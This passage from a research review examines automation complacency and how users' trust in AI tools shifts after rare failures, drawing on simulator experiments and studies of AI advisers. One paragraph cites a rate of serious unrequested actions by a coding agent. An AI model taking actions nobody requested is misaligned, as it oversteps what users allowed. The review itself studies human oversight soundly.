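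These participants saw repeated failures, but users of a good AI tool may not. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested the rarer case by including only one automation failure in a 30-minute session. Participants had a simple task, a single complex task or several tasks at once. With the simple task or several tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. With the single complex task, they did equally well in both periods.

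Attention may have slipped during the simple task because it was too dull, and during the combined tasks because they were too demanding. The decline took less than half an hour, in line with Bainbridge's warning. Reading AI summaries all afternoon may be both dull and demanding if the paralegal finds nothing wrong with them and has other work waiting.

### First failures and black swans

Someone who has never seen a machine fail may not have considered that it could. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens uses "black swan", a term popularised by Nassim Taleb, for very rare failures that users do not expect to happen, or at least not to them. In his example, a failure occurs at a rate of 0.1% across all users, but the typical user never encounters it. A user who does encounter it is facing a first failure in the sense defined earlier, and has no experience to help her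 recognise it.

Serious unrequested actions by a coding agent are a better example of black swans than the paralegal's bad summaries, which are too common. At one bad summary a month, she would see her first fairly soon, provided she noticed it. At OpenAI's rate of about 1 serious unrequested action in 1,600 tasks, a developer who gave GPT-6 Astra 500 tasks would have about a 73% chance of never seeing one. Most such developers could truthfully report that the agent had never done this, and they would be the least prepared for it.

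The harm from a first failure also depends on how much of the job the machine had taken over, which researchers call the degree of automation. The degree is low for a machine that highlights relevant information, higher for one that recommends a decision, and higher still for one that acts unless somebody stops it. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li found that a higher degree of automation lightened people's workload and improved routine performance. But it also left people less aware of the situation, and they did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

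He gives two reasons why people cope worse with a failure when more of the work is automated. They watch the automated process less, so they don't notice the failure. They also understand less of what the machine was doing when it failed, so they step in too late, do the wrong thing or do nothing. In the paralegal's office, a tool that only highlighted the notice clauses would still leave her to read them. An agent that read the contract, put the date in the calendar and drafted the notice letter would save her far more time, but if the date turned out to be wrong, she would have to start from scratch.

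Wickens adds that trust and dependence, his word for reliance, usually rise and fall together, but that the correlation is often low. For example, some people do a job themselves because they enjoy it, even when they trust the machine.

### Trust and checking after a failure

Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in an early study of how trust changes with experience. Later researchers cite it as evidence that a single failure can considerably reduce trust, which then recovers slowly. People did not always stop using the automation when they trusted it less. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) reviews research with the same kind of simulation and reports that people tended to take manual control when they had more confidence in themselves than in the machine. When a fault made the plant too hard to run by hand, they used the automation even though it was unreliable.

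Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran the experiment that best separates trust from checking, reported in *Misuse of automation*. In it, 88 engineering students oversaw a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally ran by itself, but occasionally a fault, such as a blocked valve, triggered an alarm. A computer aid then offered a diagnosis and, if the student accepted it, arranged the repair.

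Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the software could record exactly what each student had looked at. Students also had two small tasks that divided their attention. They had to note a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

The students had about four hours of training in finding faults by hand, and had to pass a test before they could take part. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before accepting it.

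Reichenbach and colleagues divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups saw the aid give 5 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and the other two saw it give 20. In one group of each pair, the aid had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start. A wrong repair left the alarm red, so a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis soon found out.

Following the wrong diagnosis at the end was a commission error. The table gives the number of students who made one.

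| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but one more error among these students would have made it non-significant.

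The length of the clean record had no significant effect. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, those who saw the longer record made fewer errors, whereas complacency would have led to more. With so few errors in total, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction, so it is weak evidence that a long run of good work is harmless.

The two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose, then fell sharply after the failure at the end, to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust dropped at once and was still down after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly, without reaching the other group's level, and dropped again after the second failure, but by less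 than after the first.

Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the early failure. The figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15. They conclude that failures affect trust much more strongly than successes do.

The Bayesian learner described earlier could produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose a student begins as if she had seen 20 correct diagnoses and 1 wrong one, so she expects about 1 in 21 to be wrong. An immediate failure raises her estimate to 1 in 11, and she needs 20 correct diagnoses to bring it back to 1 in 21. If she instead sees 20 correct diagnoses first, her estimate falls to 1 in 41, and a failure then returns it to 1 in 21. A second failure after the recovery raises her estimate to 7%, compared with 9% after an immediate first failure. The students may therefore not have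 overreacted, although other starting beliefs would fit less well and a rating out of ten is not a probability.

Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. This difference lasted the whole two hours, even as trust recovered. The extra checking did not take them measurably longer.

Reichenbach and colleagues infer that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects what they say. That is plausible, but the early failure may instead have set a habit at the start of the session, and two hours may have been too short for any habit to wear off. Checking did not decline significantly in either group, so even the students who had seen no failure were not becoming more complacent.

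The result also differs from that of the repeated gambling games described earlier, in which the effect of a rare loss wore off. Those players had no instructions about which option to choose, whereas the students knew they were supposed to check and could do so with a few clicks. An early failure may affect behaviour for longer when it reinforces a rule people already have.

### What people learn from a particular failure

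A failure can make people more careful about one thing a machine does without changing how they treat the rest. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested 23 students on a version of the same simulator. They told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check the system. During practice, half of the students also saw the aid give no alarm for two out of ten faults.

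In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time (an omission error), compared with 18.2% of those who had already experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22.2% of the first group and 18.2% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group had apparently learned more from experiencing one miss than from the warning.

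On the last fault in the session, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Having seen the aid miss faults made no difference. Students who had learned to look for missing alarms still checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, the same as the other students.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues take the two results to mean that people can judge different functions of one machine separately. They note that Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spreads from one function to another, so the question is not settled.

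Trusting each function separately is an advantage if the functions differ in reliability, because calibrated trust has to vary by task. But it is a problem when the next failure is of a new kind. A paralegal who catches a wrong notice period in an AI summary may start checking dates carefully and still not look for clauses the summary left out.

The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis varied greatly between these experiments, even though they used similar simulators. It was 74% in this experiment, 20.4% among the students in the later experiment who had seen no earlier failure, and between 20% and 75% across the earlier studies that Reichenbach and colleagues cite. The later group had to pass a skills test first and checked far more of the readings. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often people follow bad advice at work.

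### Looking without seeing

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of them had checked all the readings they needed and still followed it, while the other six had missed some.

As soon as each student decided, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Of the five who had looked at everything, four could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, despite having opened both, according to the log. The fifth remembered the contrary evidence accurately but had accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

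Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students seem to have kept checking the readings without taking in what they meant, much like Bainbridge's operators who write down numbers without noticing them. Faulty memory could partly explain the result instead, since a student who has just accepted a diagnosis might remember the readings as fitting it. But only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

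The numbers are tiny, but they matter for measuring reliance because a log of clicks would count all five students as perfect checkers. Similarly, a firm that logged whether its paralegals opened the original contracts would record a distracted glance as a check. In the rule for deciding when to check, inattention lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error, without reducing the time the check takes.

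*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, bases its explanation on attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to the one a machine is already doing. They may stop looking at the raw information, or look at it without much thought, and so miss evidence that the machine is wrong. This helps explain why people make both omission and commission errors, and why people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

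Reichenbach and colleagues describe how users could gradually come to check less. Each correct result raises a user's trust in the machine, and as her trust grows, she puts less effort into checking. Because the machine is usually right, checking less has no bad consequences, so she feels safe reducing her effort further. Noticing a failure lowers her trust and makes her check more. Their data support this effect of failures better than the gradual decline, since the students became no less thorough over 20 correct diagnoses. The decline may only appear after weeks of use, or when checking takes more than a few clicks.

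If attention is the main problem, telling people to be careful will do little to solve it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which seeing a failure sharply reduced errors, unless "prevent" means eliminate. Even in the most favourable of those experiments, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed it when it was wrong again. Trials are needed to show whether deliberate failures in training can help users of AI tools.

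### Whether the operators were complacent

Moray and Inagaki objected that a researcher cannot call an operator complacent without knowing how much she should have checked. This objection partly applies to the 1993 experiment, which measured complacency by missed failures. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. Under these models, as under the rule for checking, a sensible operator with two other jobs may look less often at a steadily reliable monitor and so miss more failures. But this does not explain why people whose monitor was steadily unreliable detected failures poorly, because they had good reason to watch it closely. The flight-simulation study described earlier did calculate the best way to divide attention,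 and it found that people with constantly reliable automation fell short of it.

The life-support experiments partly answer the objection. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm it and counted how many of them each student opened. This count measures how complete a check was, but a complete check may not be the best use of a student's time. A student who skipped one reading to answer the communication icon may have made a reasonable choice. However, the researchers had told all the students to check every diagnosis, so those who skipped readings at least did less than they were asked.

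### How far the results carry over

The participants in the life-support experiments were engineering students with hours of training on one simulated system, whereas office workers often start using a chatbot with no training. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts too, which gives some reassurance that it is not limited to students. But experts in one job may not resemble office workers who use a chatbot for everything from contracts to holiday plans.

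The aids in these experiments also failed much more often than a good generative tool does. An aid that gives 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one has failed once in 21 attempts, in a session of about two hours. At a failure rate of 1 in 200, the paralegal would usually work for weeks before seeing a failure, and none of these experiments followed people for that long. The students also had little to lose, since nobody was on board the spacecraft.

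The biggest difference is probably how easily people could find out that the machine was wrong. The simulator always had the readings needed to test a diagnosis, a trained student could open them in seconds, and the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The paralegal may have to read an eighty-page contract to check one summary. When she asks a chatbot a general legal question, she may not have a document to check the answer against, and no alarm will warn her if it is wrong.

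## Experiments in which users see an AI tool fail

In most experiments with AI tools, researchers show participants the tool's mistakes and tell them the right answer, so participants don't have to find the mistakes themselves. This lets researchers measure what people conclude from a failure they know about. Trust and reliance usually fall, though by less than the best-known study suggests. They often also fall for tasks on which the tool has made no mistakes.

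### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In most of their experiments, participants used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately than people did. Some participants first saw a series of the model's predictions and how each one turned out. Everyone then chose whether to earn money based on the model's predictions or a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

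The Bayesian paralegal described earlier could abandon a better tool after one failure without misreading her evidence. That justification does not apply to participants who had watched the model outperform them. The study provides little evidence about rare failures, however, because a prediction of a student's exact rank is nearly always at least slightly wrong. Participants therefore saw the model err almost every time, unlike users of a good generative tool.

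Later research also limits the finding. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people favoured an algorithm over human judgement, a preference called algorithm appreciation. It also cites evidence that reliance depends on whether a task seems objective, whether the user can override the algorithm, and whether the algorithm's description makes it sound like a novice or an expert.

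### How far trust falls, and for how long

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked people through a betting game with 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned whether the answer was right. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

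The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so participants could usually tell which answers to believe. After ten answers like this, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence of at least 70%. The remaining 45 answers were normal. This group bet about 5 cents per answer on average, compared with about 7 cents for a group that saw only normal answers.

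Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to answer 40 | Average bet after answer 40 | Correct judgements after answer 40 | Earnings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
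| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

Participants could bet as much that an answer was wrong as that it was right, so a low bet shows that they were unsure of their own judgment, not necessarily that they thought badly of the AI. After answer 40, the group that had seen five confident errors judged the answers almost as well as the group that had seen none. But they still bet 1.5 cents less, so their ability to judge the AI's answers had recovered before their willingness to bet on those judgments.

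Some of that caution was reasonable. Given the odds built into the simulation, a participant in the five-error group would have seen about 19 answers with a stated confidence of 70% or more over the whole game, including five wrong ones. A participant who saw only normal answers would have seen about 16, all of them right. Someone in the five-error group who remembered all those answers had good reason to bet less on confident ones, even at the end.

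The effect of a single confident error was not statistically significant, but only 27 people were in that group. The estimated drop was 0.5 cents, more than a third of the 1.4 cents for five errors, so the result does not show that one error is harmless. The error was also not a first failure in the sense used here, because participants had typically already seen about three wrong answers, all with low stated confidence. It was the first wrong answer they saw that was stated confidently, as a hallucination is.

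Anthis and colleagues measured reliance with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. In the first phase, 577 American adults each saw ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, and then a summary of the results. In the second phase, they wrote instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them, earning $0.50 for each success. The rules gave them a reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

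Those differences are small. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants may have doubted their own instructions, but that would explain only part of why the bids varied so little. Ten attempts are also a small sample, and a sensible person with some experience of AI would take that experience into account too.

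*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's reactions with a Bayesian benchmark. Its 240 participants worked through ten items of each of three kinds of task with the same simulated assistant. For each item, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about images. After each item, participants saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

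Before each task, participants had also said how much one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate. The researchers used these responses to calculate how firmly each person held the initial belief and how far a Bayesian learner with that belief would change the estimate after each result. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the Bayesian learner would. The main calculation pools right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether people react more strongly to failures than to successes.

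People let the assistant answer more often when they estimated its accuracy to be higher, and less often when they felt sure of their own ability. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant behaved similarly. So people seem to react too little when failures are frequent and feedback is immediate, whereas algorithm aversion would suggest that they react too much.

### Mistakes that nobody confirms

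At work, a user may feel sure that a tool is wrong without anyone confirming it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied a similar situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way in which the AI arrives at its advice). They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21 and could revise their estimates, but they got no feedback about who was right.

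The researchers looked for cases in which the AI seemed obviously wrong to the participant. They counted a case if the participant was at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted her, and she moved her estimate by five percentage points or less. She also had to have revised an estimate at least once before. On the photograph after each of these 3,122 cases, participants revised their estimates 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

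Most of that gap seems to come from differences between participants. People who seldom revise their estimates produce more of these cases, and they would have been less likely to revise the next estimate anyway. After the researchers adjusted for the participant, the round, the AI's advice and the participant's first estimate, an apparent mistake made revision only 0.7 percentage points less likely, a difference that could easily be chance. One of their three measures, movement towards the AI's advice, still fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

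This is weak evidence that people forgive obvious mistakes. The AI was right about 76% of the time, while participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, so some of the apparent mistakes were probably correct advice. A participant who dismisses the AI's opinion about a face also learns much less than a paralegal who opens a contract and finds that the AI gave the wrong notice period.

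The participants relied on the AI too little, even though nobody had shown them a failure. They left 79% of their estimates unchanged, and their final estimates were right 66% of the time, ten percentage points below the AI's accuracy. If the experimenters had first shown everyone a failure, the same behaviour could have been mistaken for algorithm aversion. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that saw no failure before they can attribute low reliance to seeing one.

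Low reliance on AI advice may also have causes other than a dislike of machines. Kovach and colleagues re-examined data from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in which participants received the same advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants revised their answers in much the same way under both labels.

### Failures at easy tasks

A colleague who gets a difficult tax calculation wrong loses little of our confidence, but one who cannot add up a column of figures loses a lot. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI in the same way because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. They call this human projection. In their model, a user thinks the difficulty of a task for the AI is

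λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ runs from 0, for someone who sees the AI's difficulties as they are, to 1, for someone who sees only human ones. A user with a high λ takes a failure at a humanly easy task as a sign of general weakness. That would be a fair conclusion about most people, but it can be wrong about a tool with uneven abilities.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment using 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. A 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. Participants nevertheless thought it had about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They then estimated its chance of solving one hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, and estimated again.

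In the researchers' regression, ChatGPT's failure on one of the easiest problems lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than its failure on one of the hardest. The difference was about 11 points when another group judged a human test-taker instead. People were therefore no harsher on ChatGPT than on a person for failing an easy problem, and may have been milder.

Successes had a larger effect. Solving one of the hardest problems raised the estimate for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving one of the easiest. The same habit of thought can therefore make people trust an uneven tool too much, as another of the experiments shows. Its 117 participants assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use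 the AI only for the hard problems.

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". With the humanlike version, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. Participants who saw the AI do well on hard problems seem to have concluded that it must be better at the easy ones too, although it failed a third of those.

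Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by matching them to a stock of answers vetted by people. It sometimes gives a good answer to a different question. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five real exchanges. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that a person might plausibly give after misunderstanding the question, such as replying to a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The other group saw equally useless answers that a person would be unlikely to give, such as advice on brands of baby food.

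Trust fell 75% further in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, and 39% of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of this group and 3.3% of the other used the chatbot. The difference in use is just about statistically significant, but it is a difference between roughly 6 people and 15. The experiment shows that the kind of failure matters, but because everyone saw two failures, it cannot show how many users the failures drove away.

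### Why another experiment found no extra penalty

Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern with their diagrams. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. The two groups bid an average of $0.23 and $0.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, the expected chance of success fell by 5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 cents when the reward is 50 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents, and their data are compatible with a true difference of 2 or 3 cents, so they may have missed a small effect.

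The choice of measure could also matter. In the diagram experiment, failures on easy tasks did lower people's questionnaire ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, and the mathematics experiment measured only stated beliefs. Perhaps failures on easy tasks change people's stated beliefs but not how much they pay. But the questionnaire result is fragile, because it is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. And in the parenting experiment, the odder mistakes affected people's choices as well as their ratings.

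Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failures if they can see it. The diagrams in the first phase ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy, so the failures clustered at one end and were easy to understand. Participants could therefore have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, with little effect on the average bid. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food has no such pattern to learn from. The researchers propose to test this by making the pattern harder to notice.

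Familiarity with AI may matter too. Five failures on easy diagrams led to clearly lower bids than five on hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, but not among people who followed the subject more closely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference remained after they corrected for making multiple comparisons. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their data in 2023 and 2024, and more people have probably learned since then that AI can fail at simple tasks.

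The effect is small, which is probably enough to explain why the diagram and mathematics experiments seem to disagree. The parenting experiment instead varied how strange the failed answers were. Both groups saw failures on the same questions, so the difficulty of the task was the same. An answer about the wrong product suggests that the tool did not understand the question, which is a good reason to doubt its answers to other questions.

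### From one task to another

Users have to guess how a tool will do on tasks they have not tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it answered another, and could then change their estimate.

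For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI tool's answer to one did not change people's expectations about whether it would answer the other correctly. For example, people learned little about the tool's ability at arithmetic from its correct answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to choose more revealing pairs. For random pairs, the program estimated a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the researchers trained the program on examples they had selected as likely to change people's minds.

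Failures at easy questions seemed to have the widest effect on what people expected of the tool elsewhere. According to the program, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably affect people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer would not.

The researchers also estimated how well people's expectations matched the actual performance of eight models, all now long out of date. Among users who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure it would be correct, expectations were least accurate for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight. People who had seen it answer one question expected too much of it on others. A more capable model's failures can therefore surprise its users more.

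Distrust spreads more readily after several failures in a row than after a single wrong answer. In one version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so a little over half of the drop carried over. This result falls between the two findings about operators described earlier, that people judge each function of a machine separately and that distrust of one function spreads to the rest.

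Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs about the assistant partly carried over between tasks. When a participant's final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, her first estimate for the next task, made before she saw the assistant do any of that task, was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished a task believing the assistant was 85% accurate would start the next about 15 points above someone who finished at 35%.

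Part of this may be that some people are optimistic about every task. But the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted the participant's first estimate on the next, as long as the researchers left the participant's own final estimate out of the calculation. Optimism cannot explain that result, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks, so it is better evidence that experience on one task changes expectations about another.

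Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. All three tasks used what looked like the same assistant, and a real model that is poor at one kind of text may well be poor at another. The paralegal who finds a wrong notice period in a contract summary has some reason to check the tool's letters more carefully. She would be wrong to distrust the letters as much as the summaries, or to stop checking the summaries after a month of good letters.

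### From one tool to another

Distrust can also spread to tools that had nothing to do with the failure. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied failures of AI in public services and called this effect "algorithmic transference". People generalized from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more readily than from one official's failure to other officials. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

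Biswas and colleagues describe two related experiments. Manoli and colleagues found that participants who saw an AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, and did this more than participants who saw a human do the same. Richardson and colleagues had people work with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others, which the researchers called a "one bad apple" effect.

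Harmful behaviour raises doubts about what AI systems might do as well as how accurate they are. The first of these experiments may therefore overstate how far distrust would spread after an ordinary error, such as a wrong date in a summary.

Judging one tool by another is sometimes reasonable, because many products run on the same few models and may well share weaknesses. But users often don't know which model a product uses, so they can't easily tell whether the comparison is fair. If the paralegal's firm has a summariser and a translation tool from different makers, a bad summary may make her distrust the translations without good reason.

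### How rare the failures were

Almost none of these experiments made failure rare.

| Experiment | Outputs each person saw | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | 60 | About 30%, plus up to nine confident errors |
| Anthis and colleagues | 10 | 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 30 | 10%, 40% or 70%, depending on the task |
| Kovach and colleagues | 160 | About 24%, without feedback |
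| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting chatbot | 5 | 40% |

Even the lowest of these rates, 1 in 10, is twenty times the failure rate of the paralegal's assistant. In the diagram experiment, people saw at most nine successes before the first failure. The experiments also ended within a single session, except that Dreyfuss and Raux tracked use of the parenting chatbot for three weeks.

The finding that people underreact may therefore not hold for rare failures. When the Bayesian paralegal found a bad summary after 50 good ones, her estimate of the failure rate rose by less than two percentage points. If it had risen by ten points, she would have reacted about six times as strongly as her evidence warranted. The same rise could be too small for someone who had just seen a little-known tool fail five times in ten.

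Experimenters could feasibly test a rarer first failure in a laboratory. Participants in the betting game took an average of 6.7 minutes over 60 answers, so showing someone 199 correct answers and then a wrong one would take about 22 minutes, although a paralegal would need much longer to check a contract than people need to judge made-up trivia.

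## Experiments in which failures go unnoticed

A failure can lower a user's trust only if the user finds out about it. In most of the experiments in the last section, researchers ensured this by showing participants the right answer. When researchers withhold the answer, people keep following a tool that is wrong every time. They also miss many of the errors that researchers plant for them to find.

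### An adviser that was always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* and published their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was a language model, except in part of the fourth experiment. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

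In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the last question | Feedback | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, right half the time | Switched, never right |
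|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (AI adviser) | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People followed the adviser with the better record more often when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

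The third experiment gives the best evidence about feedback because the researchers randomly chose which students received it. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. So all four percentages for that experiment measure how often students switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

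Feedback cut the share of students who followed the adviser that was never right from 48% to 21%. But among students whose adviser had always been right, it raised the share who followed the adviser's first wrong advice from 38% to 67%, a large difference even for groups of about 50. Confirming a tool's successes can therefore make its first failure more harmful, because people have better reason to believe the tool.

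Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct conversations, the AI won over 90%, which is not significantly higher. Comparing the two AI figures is a little unfair, because the AI argued for more true answers at the start than at the end. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, showed a rise from 74% to 90%. Together with the third experiment, this suggests that a confirmed good record adds some trust, although trust has little room to grow.

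### The first piece of false advice

The first experiment includes something close to a first failure. After four correct conversations, the adviser tried to persuade 24 participants who had originally chosen the right answer to switch to a wrong one. All but one (96%) did.

Most of them were probably right to switch, given what they knew. The researchers had picked the question each participant was least sure about, so participants were often close to guessing. In two of the four earlier conversations, the adviser had also corrected an answer they had been confident about. Even a Bayesian learner who started with no opinion of the adviser, a Beta(1,1) prior, would think it 83% reliable after four correct answers, which is much better than a near-guess.

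This defence is weaker for the students in the third experiment, who were 95% sure and correct, but it still applies because feedback had just shown them that two of their other confident answers were wrong. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The experiments end with this failure, so they did not measure how people would have treated the adviser's next piece of advice. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned money for right answers. The five conversations were short and took place in one sitting. The adviser was also instructed to persuade, unlike a summariser that gives the wrong notice period. On the other hand, participants had already committed to an answer when the adviser contradicted them. A paralegal who has not read the contract has no answer of her own to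 defend, so she may accept a wrong one more easily.

Participants were told in the instructions that the adviser "may not always be correct" and were asked to think critically. They still relied on it heavily. Because every participant received the warning, the experiments cannot show whether it helped.

### Noticing an error without confirmation

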